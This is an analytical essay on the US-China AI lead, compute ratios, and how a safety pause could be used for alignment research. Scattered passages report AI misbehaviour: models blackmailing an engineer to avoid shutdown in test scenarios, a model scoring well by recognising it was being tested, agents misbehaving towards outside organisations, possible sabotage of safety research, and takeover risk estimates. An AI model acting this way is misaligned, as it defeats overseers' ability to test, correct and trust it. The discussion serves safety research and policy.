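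The two countries would also have to deal with chip smuggling early. Kokotajlo thinks the United States should either enforce its export controls or repeal them, because smuggling scatters chips to places that even the Chinese government may not know about. China couldn't then prove that it was keeping a deal, even if it wanted to.

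## How large the US lead is, and what slowing would cost

Most estimates from 2026 put the United States three to nine months ahead of China in AI capability. Its advantage in compute appears much larger, with most estimates giving it five to ten times as much as China. A six-month stop would erase a six-month lead, but a country with far more compute may be able to slow down considerably without its rival gaining on it.

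### The lead in months

Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) gives the lowest estimate. It used benchmark scores to calculate that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found a gap about twice as long in cybersecurity.

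Officials and commentators mostly put the US lead at six months or more. In October, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, put it at "somewhere in the order of six months or so", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). Dan Wang gives six to nine months in *America and China*, a November essay in the Hoover Institution magazine Freedom Frequency. David Sacks had given the same range in June.

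Two estimates from the same day in April 2026 seem hard to reconcile. Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, told Congress that American models kept a clear lead in everything from mathematics to long tasks that a model carries out by itself. Rogelberg (2026), in *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI*, reported that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one had shrunk from more than 300 points in May 2023 to 39 in March 2026. Those figures come from Stanford University's AI Index, which compares models by their scores on Arena, a site where people pick the better of two answers.

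Under the usual formula for such scores, a 39-point lead means that people prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. That is close to a tie, but many everyday questions are too easy to separate two good models. A model can nearly match its rival in conversation and still be well behind at hacking computer networks, which is closer to what governments worry about. So the six-to-seven-month gap in cybersecurity is probably more relevant here than the Arena scores.

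The estimates also cover different sets of models. Raschka and Epoch AI measured open-weight models, and a Chinese company may have a better model that it keeps closed. In that case the national lead is shorter than the open-weight gap.

By contrast, unreleased American models make the US lead look smaller than it is. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July were unreleased, and OpenAI later cancelled the release of another model over safety concerns. If American companies hold their best models back for two months longer than Chinese companies do, a public gap of three months means a real gap of five. China could be hiding models too. In *Securing the AGI Laurel*, written for the Washington think tank CSIS, Barath Harithas expects China to conceal its breakthroughs until they are fully developed, and thinks the United States might discover them only one or two years later.

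The US lead is the time China will need to reach the current American level. Even a perfect benchmark would instead show how long ago American models had the scores that Chinese models have now. These lengths of time are equal only if both countries progress at the same speed. If American companies made their last three months of progress at twice China's pace, China will need six months to match it.

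Six months is a sensible working figure for the US lead over China, though three or nine wouldn't be surprising. The lead may also be growing. Ahmed (2026) reported in late November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation (*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*).

### How much a month contains

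METR tracks AI progress by time horizon. This is the length of task, in a skilled human's working time, that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), METR found that time horizons on its tasks, which mostly involve software, now double about every 3.6 months. If Chinese models follow the same curve later, a lead of L months means that American models can handle tasks

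2^(L / 3.6)

times as long. One month makes the tasks 21 percent longer. Three months make them 1.8 times as long, six months 3.2 times and nine months 5.7 times.

The best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks. On the current trend, a model six months behind would manage about eight and a half hours, or roughly one working day instead of more than three. If time horizons doubled only once a year, the leading model's would be just 1.4 times as long as that of a model six months behind.

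The uncertainty about the lead is therefore bigger than it sounds, because the difference between a three-month lead and a nine-month lead is a factor of 3 in the length of task a model can do. A single release on either side can also move the measured gap by a month or more, so it would be unwise to plan a slowdown around the latest benchmark result.

### The lead in chips

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for Forethought, Parrack (2026) thinks the real US advantage is a "multiyear lead on compute", which Parrack puts at about 9 to 1, and that months are the wrong measure of the lead. Parrack assumes that pacing would be good for safety and asks only whether the US lead is large enough to allow it.

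Other estimates of the compute advantage are mostly lower. Wang puts it at roughly seven times. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December analysis by the research firm Rhodium Group, gives a ratio of about 6 before any tightening of controls, based on comparing chips installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms. The AI Futures Project's compute shares for 2024 give a ratio of 5.

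CSIS projected 14.3 million American AI accelerators and 4.6 million Chinese ones by the end of 2025, a ratio of about 3 to 1. American chips are more powerful, so the ratio in computing power is higher. But the count leaves out chips smuggled into China, which would lower the ratio.

China makes very little of this compute itself. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, estimates that Huawei will produce 4 percent of Nvidia's computing power in 2026, even on the aggressive assumption that it makes two million chips. Anthropic cites the same figure. In a Hudson Institute piece, David Feith cites a lower estimate from IFP, that Huawei will make only 1 to 2 percent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States this year. Sullivan also put China's output at 4 percent, but said that smuggling and remote access raise its effective share to nearly 40 percent.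 If he meant 40 percent of Nvidia's output, the ratio is only 2.5 to 1.

Most of the 4.6 million chips in the CSIS count are Nvidia models made for the Chinese market, so China depends heavily on American-designed chips that the United States could, in principle, withhold.

A compute advantage of 6 or 9 to 1 seems too big for a lead of only six months, since Astral Codex Ten estimates that a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years. According to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), part of the explanation is that export controls do more damage to a whole AI industry than to any single training run. A country short of chips can still collect enough to train one impressive model, but it then has too few left to serve millions of users or test thousands of research ideas. Benchmarks compare the best single models, where a chip shortage shows least.

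Chinese developers have also learned to get more work out of each chip. Chan describes models that activate only some of their parts for each piece of text, and others that store their numbers in a very compact form. American companies use these methods too, but Chinese companies have put more effort into them out of necessity. Distillation and theft narrow the US lead further.

### From chips to research speed

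Parrack's argument depends on how much faster a company does research when it has more compute. Extra chips let it run more experiments at once and, as AI takes over more of the research, run more AI systems to do it. But some steps have to wait for others, so research speeds up by less than the increase in chips.

A leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, by Parrack's estimate. This is well below the national ratio, presumably because more American companies share the country's chips. Parrack thinks the advantage might make research about 1.9 times as fast if both companies have equally capable AI. Those two figures imply that research speed rises with roughly the square root of compute:

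3.5^0.51 ≈ 1.9

The American company can then match China's pace while running at 1 / 1.9 of its full speed, or about 53 percent. By the same rule, this takes only 1 / 3.5 of its research compute, or 29 percent. It could use the other 71 percent for safety and security or to serve customers, without China getting any closer.

If dangerous AI is twelve months away at full American speed, slowing to 53 percent delays it by almost eleven months without shrinking the lead. This is nearly the year that Amodei hopes for. Parrack also suggests a milder slowdown, in which the United States uses twice as much compute for research as China does. On the square-root rule, American research would then run at about three quarters of its full speed, 1.4 times as fast as China's, and the lead would grow by about five months a year.

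Parrack's other use for the compute is running AI models rather than developing them. Even if both countries had equally good AI, the United States could run about nine times as much of it, enough to put several AI defenders against every Chinese AI attacker. If China spent half its compute on research and the United States spent the same amount, the American advantage in the remaining compute would be 17 to 1. For every unit of compute China has, the United States has 9, so after each spends 0.5 on research, the United States has 8.5 left and China has 0.5.

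But this assumes that the whole United States spends only as much on research as China. If four competing American companies each matched the Chinese total, they would use 2 units and the ratio would fall to 14 to 1. That is still a huge advantage, so there is less reason to fear that a slowdown would leave the US defenceless, unless China gets AI so much better that numbers stop mattering.

### Accidents cost time too

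A company working at full speed may be making less progress than it seems. Parrack estimates that failed training runs, forced pauses and the cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months. OpenAI has also notified more than 100 organisations that its agents may have misbehaved towards them. Parrack argues that if a steadier pace prevents such accidents, it might not slow the United States down at all and could even be faster than sprinting.

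Avoiding accidents can make up for a modest slowdown. A company that loses one month a year to accidents makes eleven months of progress, so a competitor without accidents could run about 8 percent slower and keep up. If the company lost three months, the competitor could run 25 percent slower. A competitor running at half speed would fall behind in either case.

It is also unclear how much of this lost time reduces the national lead. A cancelled release costs a company revenue, but its researchers can keep using the model and learning from it. If OpenAI stops for a month while Anthropic has the best model, the lead over China doesn't change. The argument would be stronger if Parrack showed that accidents delay every leading company, or that a major accident would cause the government to shut the industry down temporarily.

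### If China pools its chips

China could put most of its chips into one project while American companies each keep their own. CSIS considers this the decisive issue, because one Chinese company could then keep up even if China has fewer chips in total than the US. Harithas thinks China can already assemble clusters of 100,000 chips, as large as those used for the biggest American training runs he describes, and may be able to reach 300,000 to 500,000.

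If China pools 10 percent of the world's compute, as the AI Futures Project imagines in *Why America Wins*, the American front-runner's advantage is only 1.5 or 2 to 1. The table applies the square-root rule to this case and several others. The last column converts a six-month lead into months of Chinese work.

| Situation | Compute ratio | American research speed (China = 1) | Share of full speed that holds the lead | Lead after a year at half speed |
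|---|---|---|---|---|
| China pools, American front-runner has 15% of world compute | 1.5 | 1.2 | 81% | 1.4 months |
| China pools, American front-runner has 20% | 2 | 1.4 | 70% | 2.5 months |
| Company against company, as Parrack estimates | 3.5 | 1.9 | 53% | 5.4 months |
| The same, but China loses half its compute | 7 | 2.7 | 37% | 10.2 months |
| Both countries pool all their chips | 9 | 3.1 | 33% | 12.4 months |

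Pooling makes a slowdown use up much more of the US lead, but slowing down is still possible. Even in the worst case here, American companies could run about a fifth slower indefinitely without losing any of their lead. Halving their speed for a year would use up most of it.

China may not go this far. According to Chan, Chinese policymakers care less about being first to human-level AI than about getting AI into factories, hospitals and government offices. A project that took two thirds of the country's chips would leave few for those uses. The AI Futures Project considers its own assumption conservative, because it has China centralising almost everything and the United States almost nothing.

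Pooling also works less well over time. Harithas expects a single frontier model to need millions of chips by 2030 if current trends continue, and doubts that a mix of smuggled, modified and domestically made chips would be enough. The United States could pool its chips too, as it does in the slowdown ending of AI 2027, but that requires a merger the companies may resist.

### If the chips leak

The compute advantage depends on keeping American chips out of China, which the United States hasn't done very well so far. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022 that researchers use as a unit of compute.) The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's total compute. Indictments and press investigations alone account for nearly 300,000.

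Trade statistics suggest that the smuggling is substantial. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, compares Taiwan's reported server exports to China with China's reported server imports from Taiwan. The Chinese figure is 75 times as high. Taiwan records where a server is shipped, while China records where it was made, so a Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figure.

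Some of these are ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. But servers coming through Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 each, and Nanos and colleagues argue that only AI servers cost that much. They estimate that over 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China.

In November the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese developers from renting American chips in foreign data centres. The rule also requires licences for chip sales to five countries, mostly in Southeast Asia, where the risk of smuggling is high. Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturers to halt shipments of AI servers to four of these countries. But Chinese companies may still build data centres inside the United States and use them from China.

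Rhodium Group estimated the ratio of US to Chinese compute under two policies. If the US government strictly enforces its export controls and withdraws licences to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China, the ratio rises from 6 to 12 in 2027. By 2030 it is 17 if China's chip industry struggles and 5 if it does well. If President Trump instead makes a deal that lets Chinese companies rent compute from American cloud providers, the ratio peaks at 7 in 2027. By 2030 it falls to 5 if China's chip industry struggles and 3 if it does well.

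Strict enforcement therefore makes the most reliable difference in the next year or two. By 2030, the ratio is the same under a strict policy if China's chip industry succeeds as under a loose policy if it fails. This suggests that a slowdown would set the United States back least in about 2027, provided it enforces the controls first. Rhodium Group considers a muddled mix of the two policies most likely, partly because Washington fears Chinese retaliation.

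Openly selling chips to China would damage the US lead more than smuggling does. Astral Codex Ten cites an IFP calculation that a proposed change to the export rules would cut the US compute advantage over China from 10–30x to about 2x. If the aim is to stay ahead, a politician who opposes safety rules because of China but supports such sales has his priorities backwards.

Chan is less enthusiastic about export controls than most people who want a longer lead. He accepts that they have slowed Chinese AI in the near term, but thinks they also sent China's effort to make its own chips "into high gear". Chinese chipmakers had 41 percent of China's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone held over 90 percent before 2023.

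That evidence is weaker than it looks, because the Chinese share was bound to rise once Nvidia couldn't sell its best chips in China. But Chan also cites plans to raise production of advanced wafers from 20,000 to 100,000 a year within one or two years. If he is right, the controls give the United States a larger advantage now and a smaller one later. The AI Futures Project thinks strict controls on chipmaking equipment could delay Chinese self-sufficiency until the late 2030s. If so, the tradeoff is clearly worth it for anyone who expects the dangerous period to come soon.

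### Whether research speed follows compute

The factor of 1.9 is the weakest number in Parrack's argument, and Parrack presents it as a rough estimate. If research speed rose only with the fourth root of compute, an advantage of 3.5 to 1 would make American research 1.4 times as fast instead of 1.9, and companies could slow only to 73 percent of full speed without the lead shrinking. Extra compute may add less speed than assumed because large training runs take months however many experiments run beside them, and more chips can't make up for a shortage of good ideas.

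Kokotajlo's guess about a 20 percent cap on research compute gives some independent support for the square-root rule. Under that rule, a cut from half to 20 percent slows progress by 37 percent, in the middle of his range of 25 to 50 percent. The AI Futures Project also points out that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on staff, which would be odd if more chips didn't speed up its research.

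Estimates of the lead haven't grown as the 1.9 figure implies they should. If American companies had moved at 1.9 times China's speed, a six-month lead in June would have grown to about ten and a half months by November. But Sacks put the lead at six to nine months in June, and Wang gave the same range in November. Both estimates are rough, and the compute advantage should matter more as AI does more of the research, so this doesn't refute the 1.9 figure. It does suggest that something has been cancelling much of the advantage.

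One possible explanation is that China copies American advances. If so, an American slowdown would shrink the lead less than it seems, because it would slow China too. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason for the United States to regulate its own companies even before it has a deal with China. If the square-root rule is too generous instead, a slowdown would shrink the lead by about as much as simple arithmetic suggests.

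Electricity could also limit the US advantage in chips. Rogelberg cites an energy analyst who says China has about twice the generating capacity it needs, and a Goldman Sachs warning that the ageing American grid could hold AI back. The AI Futures Project doesn't expect power to be a big obstacle by 2027 or 2028.

### Safety rules are much cheaper than a slowdown

People who say that safety won't make America lose the race are often talking about ordinary regulation. The best-known example is Scott Alexander's November 2025 estimate on Astral Codex Ten. He looked at bills in California and New York and a proposed federal law, which would mainly require large companies to publish their safety policies, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and report dangerous results.

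Alexander notes that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that run similar tests, spend about $5 million and $15 million a year. If a large company had to spend $25 million on tests and at least $25 billion training its next big model, the tests would add at most a thousandth to the cost. People at AI companies told him that delays and extra staff make the real cost about ten times as high, or about 1 percent. He allows another 1 percent for what safety advocates are likely to ask for next. Together, these would let the United States train a model about 9.8 times as big as China's best, instead of 10 times.

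This estimate seems right for the cost of testing models while developing them as fast as before. Even if a 1 percent cost made research a full 1 percent slower, the country would lose only about four days a year. But the estimate doesn't cover pacing, which means deliberately developing models more slowly. Alexander leaves out pauses because most people who want one want China to pause as well.

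In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies publish how they use their compute, with an independent auditor checking the figures, and then limit the share that goes into improving capabilities. In their example, a company uses 64 percent of its compute for this. They estimate that capping the share at 15 percent from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year.

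Such a cap would remove about 77 percent of the example company's research compute, compared with the 1 or 2 percent in Alexander's estimate. Under the square-root rule, the company would work at about 48 percent of full speed. That is slightly below the 53 percent that would keep the US lead constant on Parrack's figures, so the United States would lose about one month of its lead per year. If China pooled its chips and the American front-runner had twice the compute of the Chinese project, the loss would be nearly four months per year, and a six-month lead would last about a year and a half.

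The effect on companies' income is less clear than the effect on their speed. In Larsen and Dean's example of a somewhat looser cap, set at 20 percent, the share of compute that serves customers rises from 19 to 51 percent. A company short of chips for its existing products might earn more at first, but it would lose customers later if a competitor outside the agreement had better models.

A slowdown could be safer if China slowed down too. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) says a country considering pacing must also seriously pursue Chinese restraint. Sullivan doesn't think China is ready for an agreement on pacing. Stricter chip controls would slow China without its consent, and the United States could impose them before slowing its own companies.

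## How much time safety work needs

The working figure for the United States' lead is about six months, which is long enough for some kinds of safety work but much too short for others. Amodei hopes for a year or two, while Lifland expects the work to take many years. These are judgements, because nobody has yet aligned an AI smarter than people. They depend heavily on how much alignment research AI can do in a month, on which there is some evidence.

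### From ten years to almost nothing

The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt sorts the possibilities by how much time governments and companies are willing to provide. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, describes four main cases:

| Plan | Who provides the time | How much | What happens in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years | Heavy investment in safety while AI advances slowly |
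| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | A concentrated safety effort |
| C | The leading company, out of its own lead | 2 to 9 months | Work on misalignment, then a quick and possibly "janky" handoff |
| D | Almost nobody, because the company's leaders are unwilling | Almost none | A small team with little compute gets what safety research it can out of the AI and prepares a handoff |

A handoff means letting AIs take over the work of building and aligning their successors. Kokotajlo labels his plans with the same letters as Greenblatt but defines them a little differently. In Kokotajlo's Plan C the government makes the rules, whereas in Greenblatt's a company decides for itself.

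Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent under Plan A, in which governments agree on a ten-year slowdown, and at 75 percent under Plan E, in which hardly anyone at the company works on preventing a takeover. Time explains only part of that difference. Governments that could agree on such a slowdown would probably be more careful in other ways too, so a reckless company that got ten years wouldn't reduce its risk to 7 percent. After weighing how likely and how dangerous each plan is, Greenblatt still thinks safety advocates should mostly work on Plans C and D.

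Buck Shlegeris argues in *Ten people on the inside* that even under Plan D, ten thoughtful employees with a minimal budget could substantially reduce the risk at their company. He wants researchers elsewhere to do safety work that those employees could adopt. Outsiders can do much of this work before the dangerous period starts, so it doesn't use up anyone's lead.

### How a company would spend a few months

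The alignment roadmap for AI 2040, which Greenblatt co-wrote, works out Plan C in more detail. A third party's summary, *Distillation of the AI2040 Alignment Roadmap*, gives its assumptions. The leading company will accept large costs to reduce the risk, such as slowing down for several months, but its leaders still lean towards pressing on. A competitor, American or foreign, will overtake it within 1 to 12 months. The plan then has four phases:

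1. Preparation lasts until AI makes the labour in AI research three times as fast. Until then, AIs are too weak to be a major danger or to transform safety work.
2. AIs become capable enough that scheming, or secretly working against their developers, is a serious concern. They also become very useful for safety research. The company keeps improving its models while it guards against the danger and learns to get good safety work out of them.
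3. The company pauses once its AI is capable enough to take over both AI research and safety research, whether or not it is aligned. It spends most of its lead on making that AI trustworthy.
4. The company hands off to the AI. Some of the lead has to remain, because the AI must then stay ahead of careless competitors or find a way to stop them.

The first phase may already be over. Cotra roughly estimates that AI makes research labour at Anthropic about ten times as fast, well past the threshold of three times.

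During the pause, researchers would build tests of the AI's behaviour and adjust its training until it passes. They would hold some tests back to see whether the good behaviour carries over. A scheming AI might behave well only because it recognises a test, so they would also create misaligned models on purpose and practise detecting and correcting them.

The roadmap puts the pause late because AI can then help most with safety work and stronger models are more useful to study. But a company with a long lead can also take an earlier pause. And if China's progress comes mostly from stolen American models, an early slowdown would use up almost none of the American lead, so American companies might match China's pace.

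Some work would take more than a few months at any plausible speed. One alternative to trusting AI is whole brain emulation, a working copy of a human mind on a computer. The roadmap's very tentative estimate is that this would take three to five years, even with powerful AI and perhaps trillions of dollars. That makes it very hard under Plan B and almost hopeless under Plan C.

The roadmap, a rough draft, calls takeover by a misaligned AI "arguably the most likely outcome" under its own plan. Lifland and colleagues give a somewhat more hopeful example, with numbers meant only as an illustration, in which the risk is 75 percent at full speed and about 40 percent if the government limits the risk companies may take while keeping the country ahead of China. At the short end of Plan C, *What's the short timeline plan?* offers suggestions for a company that won't accept a delay of more than three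 months, but calls them nowhere near sufficient.

### How many months of research fit into one

AI may let a company do more research in a month than humans could alone. At AI 2027's research multiplier of 20, a company would do 40 months of human-pace research in two months. But the multiplier measures progress in making AI more capable, and alignment research may not speed up as much.

Greenblatt expects it to lag well behind. While AI raises the speed of research labour from 3 to 15 times the human level, he expects safety research to go only about 3 times as fast on average. One of his estimates raises the first speed-up to the power of 0.6 to get the second. A factor of 20 then becomes

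20^0.6 ≈ 6

and two months hold 12 months of safety research instead of 40. This stretches his rule a little, since it concerns labour and AI 2027's multiplier covers the whole research process. It is still a more sensible starting point than assuming that alignment speeds up just as much as everything else.

The lag exists because AI learns best where somebody can check the answer. It's easy to test whether a program runs, but an argument that a future AI will stay honest can sound excellent and still be wrong. Much of alignment research consists of such arguments. Models are also good at producing plausible philosophy, which makes the bad arguments harder to spot.

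Checking by humans is a more basic limit, because people don't read faster when AIs write faster. Say that human checking makes up a share h of alignment work at normal speed, and that AI does the rest r times as fast. The work as a whole then goes

1 / (h + (1 − h) / r)

times as fast. For r = 20:

| Share of the work that is human checking | Overall speed-up | Research done in two months | Research done in six months |
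|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 40 months | 120 months |
| 5% | 10.3 | 21 months | 62 months |
| 10% | 6.9 | 14 months | 41 months |
| 25% | 3.5 | 7 months | 21 months |
| 50% | 1.9 | 4 months | 11 months |

A small amount of checking removes most of the benefit. If checking makes up a tenth of the work, the speed-up can never exceed 10, however fast the AI gets. Greenblatt's factor of 6 corresponds to a share of about 12 percent. The roadmap predicts that an AI smarter than the one at the pause wouldn't speed up the research, because it would have to wait for people to understand what it had done.

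More people would help. In AI 2027 the alignment team grows to five times its original size. If checking takes up 25 percent of the work and can be split equally across the larger team, the speed-up rises from 3.5 to 11.4, which has the same effect as more than tripling the length of the lead. But a company would have to find and train these people before the pause, because someone who needs two months to learn how the models work would add very little during a two-month lead.

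A company that went from spending 5 percent of its compute on safety to spending all of it would learn about safety only 2.74 times as fast, the economist Li Gan calculates in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). Gan assumes that half of what a company learns about safety, such as what it learns from watching models in use, needs no dedicated compute, and that the other half grows with the square root of the compute spent on safety.

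### What AI researchers can do now

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, is optimistic about automating this research. In *Alignment is not solved*, he argues that if people can work out how to align superintelligence, a human-level automated researcher can too, and that such a researcher is close. During 2025, Anthropic's AI Claude went from writing some of the research code to writing nearly all of it. It could also run standard experiments mostly by itself, search other models for misalignment, and do most of the transcript reading.

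Those are the parts of research that come with clear instructions. According to the roadmap, current AIs are better at coding and at AI research in general than at safety work, much of which is hard to check. It suggests testing AIs directly on the harder parts. Researchers could ask an AI to rediscover unpublished safety results, or give it only what people knew in 2005 and see whether its ideas about AI strategy make sense in hindsight.

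Letting AIs check each other could get around the limit on human checking, but AI graders will approve a lot of bad research if they share the weaknesses of the AI that wrote it, or prefer that AI's work to better work by humans.

Models are improving quickly, with METR's time horizons doubling about every 3.6 months. But METR measures these mostly on software tasks, so they are weaker evidence about open-ended work. For now, a 20-fold speedup in alignment research seems to be only a hope for future models.

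### Whether the fixes work

Extra time reduces the danger only if researchers can tell a real fix from an apparent one. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, describes a case in which researchers nearly mistook one for the other. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0 percent misaligned in Anthropic's tests, he says, because it had become much better at noticing when it was being tested.

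Training can produce the same illusion. In fictional scenarios from an earlier Anthropic study, many models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on dilemmas similar to those scenarios. Its score on the test improved, but it did no better on separate audits. *AI Safety at the Frontier: Paper Highlights of May and June* notes that this kind of training also ruins the test as a warning signal. A company in a hurry could easily do this and end its pause with a model that scores better but otherwise behaves the same, and with one fewer way to notice the problem.

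Kutasov and colleagues also found that models behaved better after training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why) and stories about AIs behaving admirably. The improvement carried over to situations very different from the training. Teaching a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on one test to about zero. These experiments used older models, but they are good evidence that alignment research can make progress within months.

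How far that progress extends is less clear. Training on principles carried over to other situations, while training on dilemmas like those in the test didn't, and telling such methods apart takes careful experiments. Evan Hubinger, also at Anthropic, thinks most current models are pretty well aligned, but his essay on the subject is titled *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*.

Interpretability could help because it looks inside a model, not only at its behaviour. *AI Safety at the Frontier* describes a new tool that builds on evidence that models can report on their own internal workings. It says the tool is already useful in audits before release, as long as researchers confirm its suggestions by other means. AI 2027 relies on a much bigger advance in interpretability, which Agent-4 achieves in secret. Without such an advance, researchers in a short pause would depend mostly on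 the AI's behaviour and what it writes down.

An AI's written reasoning may also leave out some of its thinking. AI 2027's Safer-1 depends on readable reasoning, which the roadmap considers the most promising fallback if testing fails. But in the scenario the roadmap mainly plans for, AIs already do some of their thinking in a form people can't read, and the tools for decoding it are only slightly useful. Lifland and colleagues count readable reasoning among the safer but more expensive ways to build AI, so a company with a rival catching up would be tempted to give it up.

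All of this assumes that the AI doing the research is trying to help. If it isn't, a higher multiplier means more sabotaged research to check. The company can use an older model that it trusts more, as OpenBrain does, but it then loses speed. Lifland and colleagues suggest a similar general rule that would limit companies to models at least nine months old for AI research. This would delay when an AI could sabotage the work or align its successor to itself.

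### What different leads might buy

Gan models these uncertainties, taking the main assumptions from an example by Lifland and colleagues. In the model, going at full speed from an AI that fully automates coding to one that beats top experts at virtually every mental task takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan then sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start, with the usual 5 percent of compute on safety, lowers the risk to 40 percent. The figures therefore follow from these judgements and aren't independent evidence that a year is enough.

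If the company also moves its research compute into safety during the pause, each month removes about 17 percent of the danger that remains. After a pause of L months the risk is roughly

1 − e^(−H), where H = 1.39 × e^(−0.186 × L)

The table applies this to several leads. It adds the small risk from the existing model during the pause and shows what happens if safety research is less productive than Gan assumes.

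| Length of the pause | Risk at Gan's productivity | At half of it | At a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 3 months | 55% | 65% | 70% |
| 6 months | 37% | 55% | 65% |
| 12 months | 15% | 37% | 55% |
| 24 months | 3% | 15% | 37% |

Halving the productivity of safety research does as much harm as halving the lead. A six-month pause might therefore bring the risk down to 37 percent or only to 65 percent, depending on how productive the research is. Every month helps somewhat, but there is no length at which the problem is suddenly solved. Even a three-month lead is worth having if the research works.

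The model probably overestimates the benefit of an early pause, because it assumes that what researchers learn from today's AI will remain just as useful for much stronger AI. One reason to doubt this assumption is that training on test-like dilemmas didn't carry over even to separate audits of the same AI model. Gan finds that if half of the knowledge loses its value by the end, a 12-month pause at the start leaves a risk of about 31 percent instead of 15.

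A government that wants to guarantee a low level of risk needs more time. Gan considers a risk ceiling of about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies. Staying under it requires safety research to make the final model about 57 times less dangerous than it would otherwise be, which would take at least 17.2 months even if all compute went to safety. A 12-month lead allows 30 months for this work, because the 18 months of normal development also count. To finish in time, research must be at least 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes. With a six-month lead, the minimum rises to 72 percent. Both minimums would be higher in practice, because the company also has to spend some compute on building the AI.

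### When to take the time

Lifland and colleagues think extra time is most useful late in an intelligence explosion, when smarter AIs can help with alignment. They see a drawback in limits that slow development evenly, because these gain most of the extra time early on. In line with this view, the roadmap puts its pause at the point where AI can do all the research.

In Gan's main case, three quarters of the danger falls in the last three of the 18 months, and knowledge gained early protects against all of it, so an immediate pause is best. If safety research instead becomes three times as productive by the end and half of the early knowledge loses its value, the best time to start a 12-month pause is a little after month nine. Even then, waiting lowers the risk only from 30 to 27 percent.

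The more AI speeds up safety research, the stronger the case for waiting. If AI made the research 20 times as fast by the end, a month spent on it late would probably achieve far more than a month spent early. The present evidence better fits a factor of 3 or 6, in which case a company gains little by holding out for the ideal moment and may miss it. For a lead of six months, a reasonable compromise is to slow down somewhat now, if that uses up little of the lead, and save most of it for when AI does most of the research.

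Pausing too late can increase the risk. In Gan's model, this happens if the pause starts after about month 16, because the existing AI is already very dangerous to keep running and there is little later danger left to prevent. This assumes that the company keeps using its newest AI during the pause. If it shuts that AI down and works with an older one, as OpenBrain eventually does, a late pause is less dangerous but the research is slower.

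### Which leads are long enough

A lead of one or two months is enough to stop using a model that looks misaligned, go back to an older one and repeat the most important tests. It is probably not enough to invent and check a new training method, unless alignment research speeds up far more than Greenblatt expects.

Six months would be much more useful. At his factor of 6, the company could do three years of human-pace research in that time, and work like that of Kutasov and colleagues suggests that some of this research would succeed. The company would still be taking a large gamble at the end, because it would have had little time to test whether its fixes hold up in stronger models.

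With a lead of one to three years, a developer could discover that its first safety method had failed and try another. Kokotajlo expects developers to need several attempts, so this seems to be the shortest lead that offers a decent chance of real confidence in safety. Greenblatt estimates that reducing the risk to 7 percent would take about ten years, far longer than any national lead provides.

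### When extra time would be wasted

A long pause achieves little if the company doesn't use it for safety. The simplest pause that Lifland and colleagues propose would make companies spend all their compute on serving customers. They see it as a stopgap and would prefer to allow safety research if regulators could reliably tell it apart from capabilities research. In Gan's model, a 12-month pause of this kind leaves a risk of about 57 percent, compared with 15 percent if the research compute goes to safety. If safety research produced nothing, a pause would only add months of exposure to the existing AI.

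Researchers also waste time when they improve scores on tests the AI can recognise, or collect results from AIs faster than anyone can check them. In either case, the company should build better tests or train more people to check results before adding more research.

Much of the preparation has to happen before the slowdown. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (2026) warns that the pacing strategy it favors will be impossible to carry out without preparation now. Safety work also needs early preparation. A company that starts a six-month pause with trained checkers, unused tests and a trusted older model can begin its experiments in the first week, while one that has to create all three may have only a month or two left for alignment.

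## Whether theft and copying would erase the lead

A six-month lead lasts six months only if China has to do the work of catching up itself. It could skip much of that work by stealing the weights of an American model, by learning American research methods from staff or spies, or by distilling the models American companies sell. A slowdown could make theft more damaging, because a company that has slowed down makes little progress beyond what was stolen.

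### What each leak passes on

Stealing a model's weights gives the thief a complete model at once. RAND calls weights the "crown jewels" of a developer's work because they hold the result of all its spending on data, algorithms and compute. The thief can run as many copies as its chips allow and use them for AI research, but it still has to work out how to build a better model.

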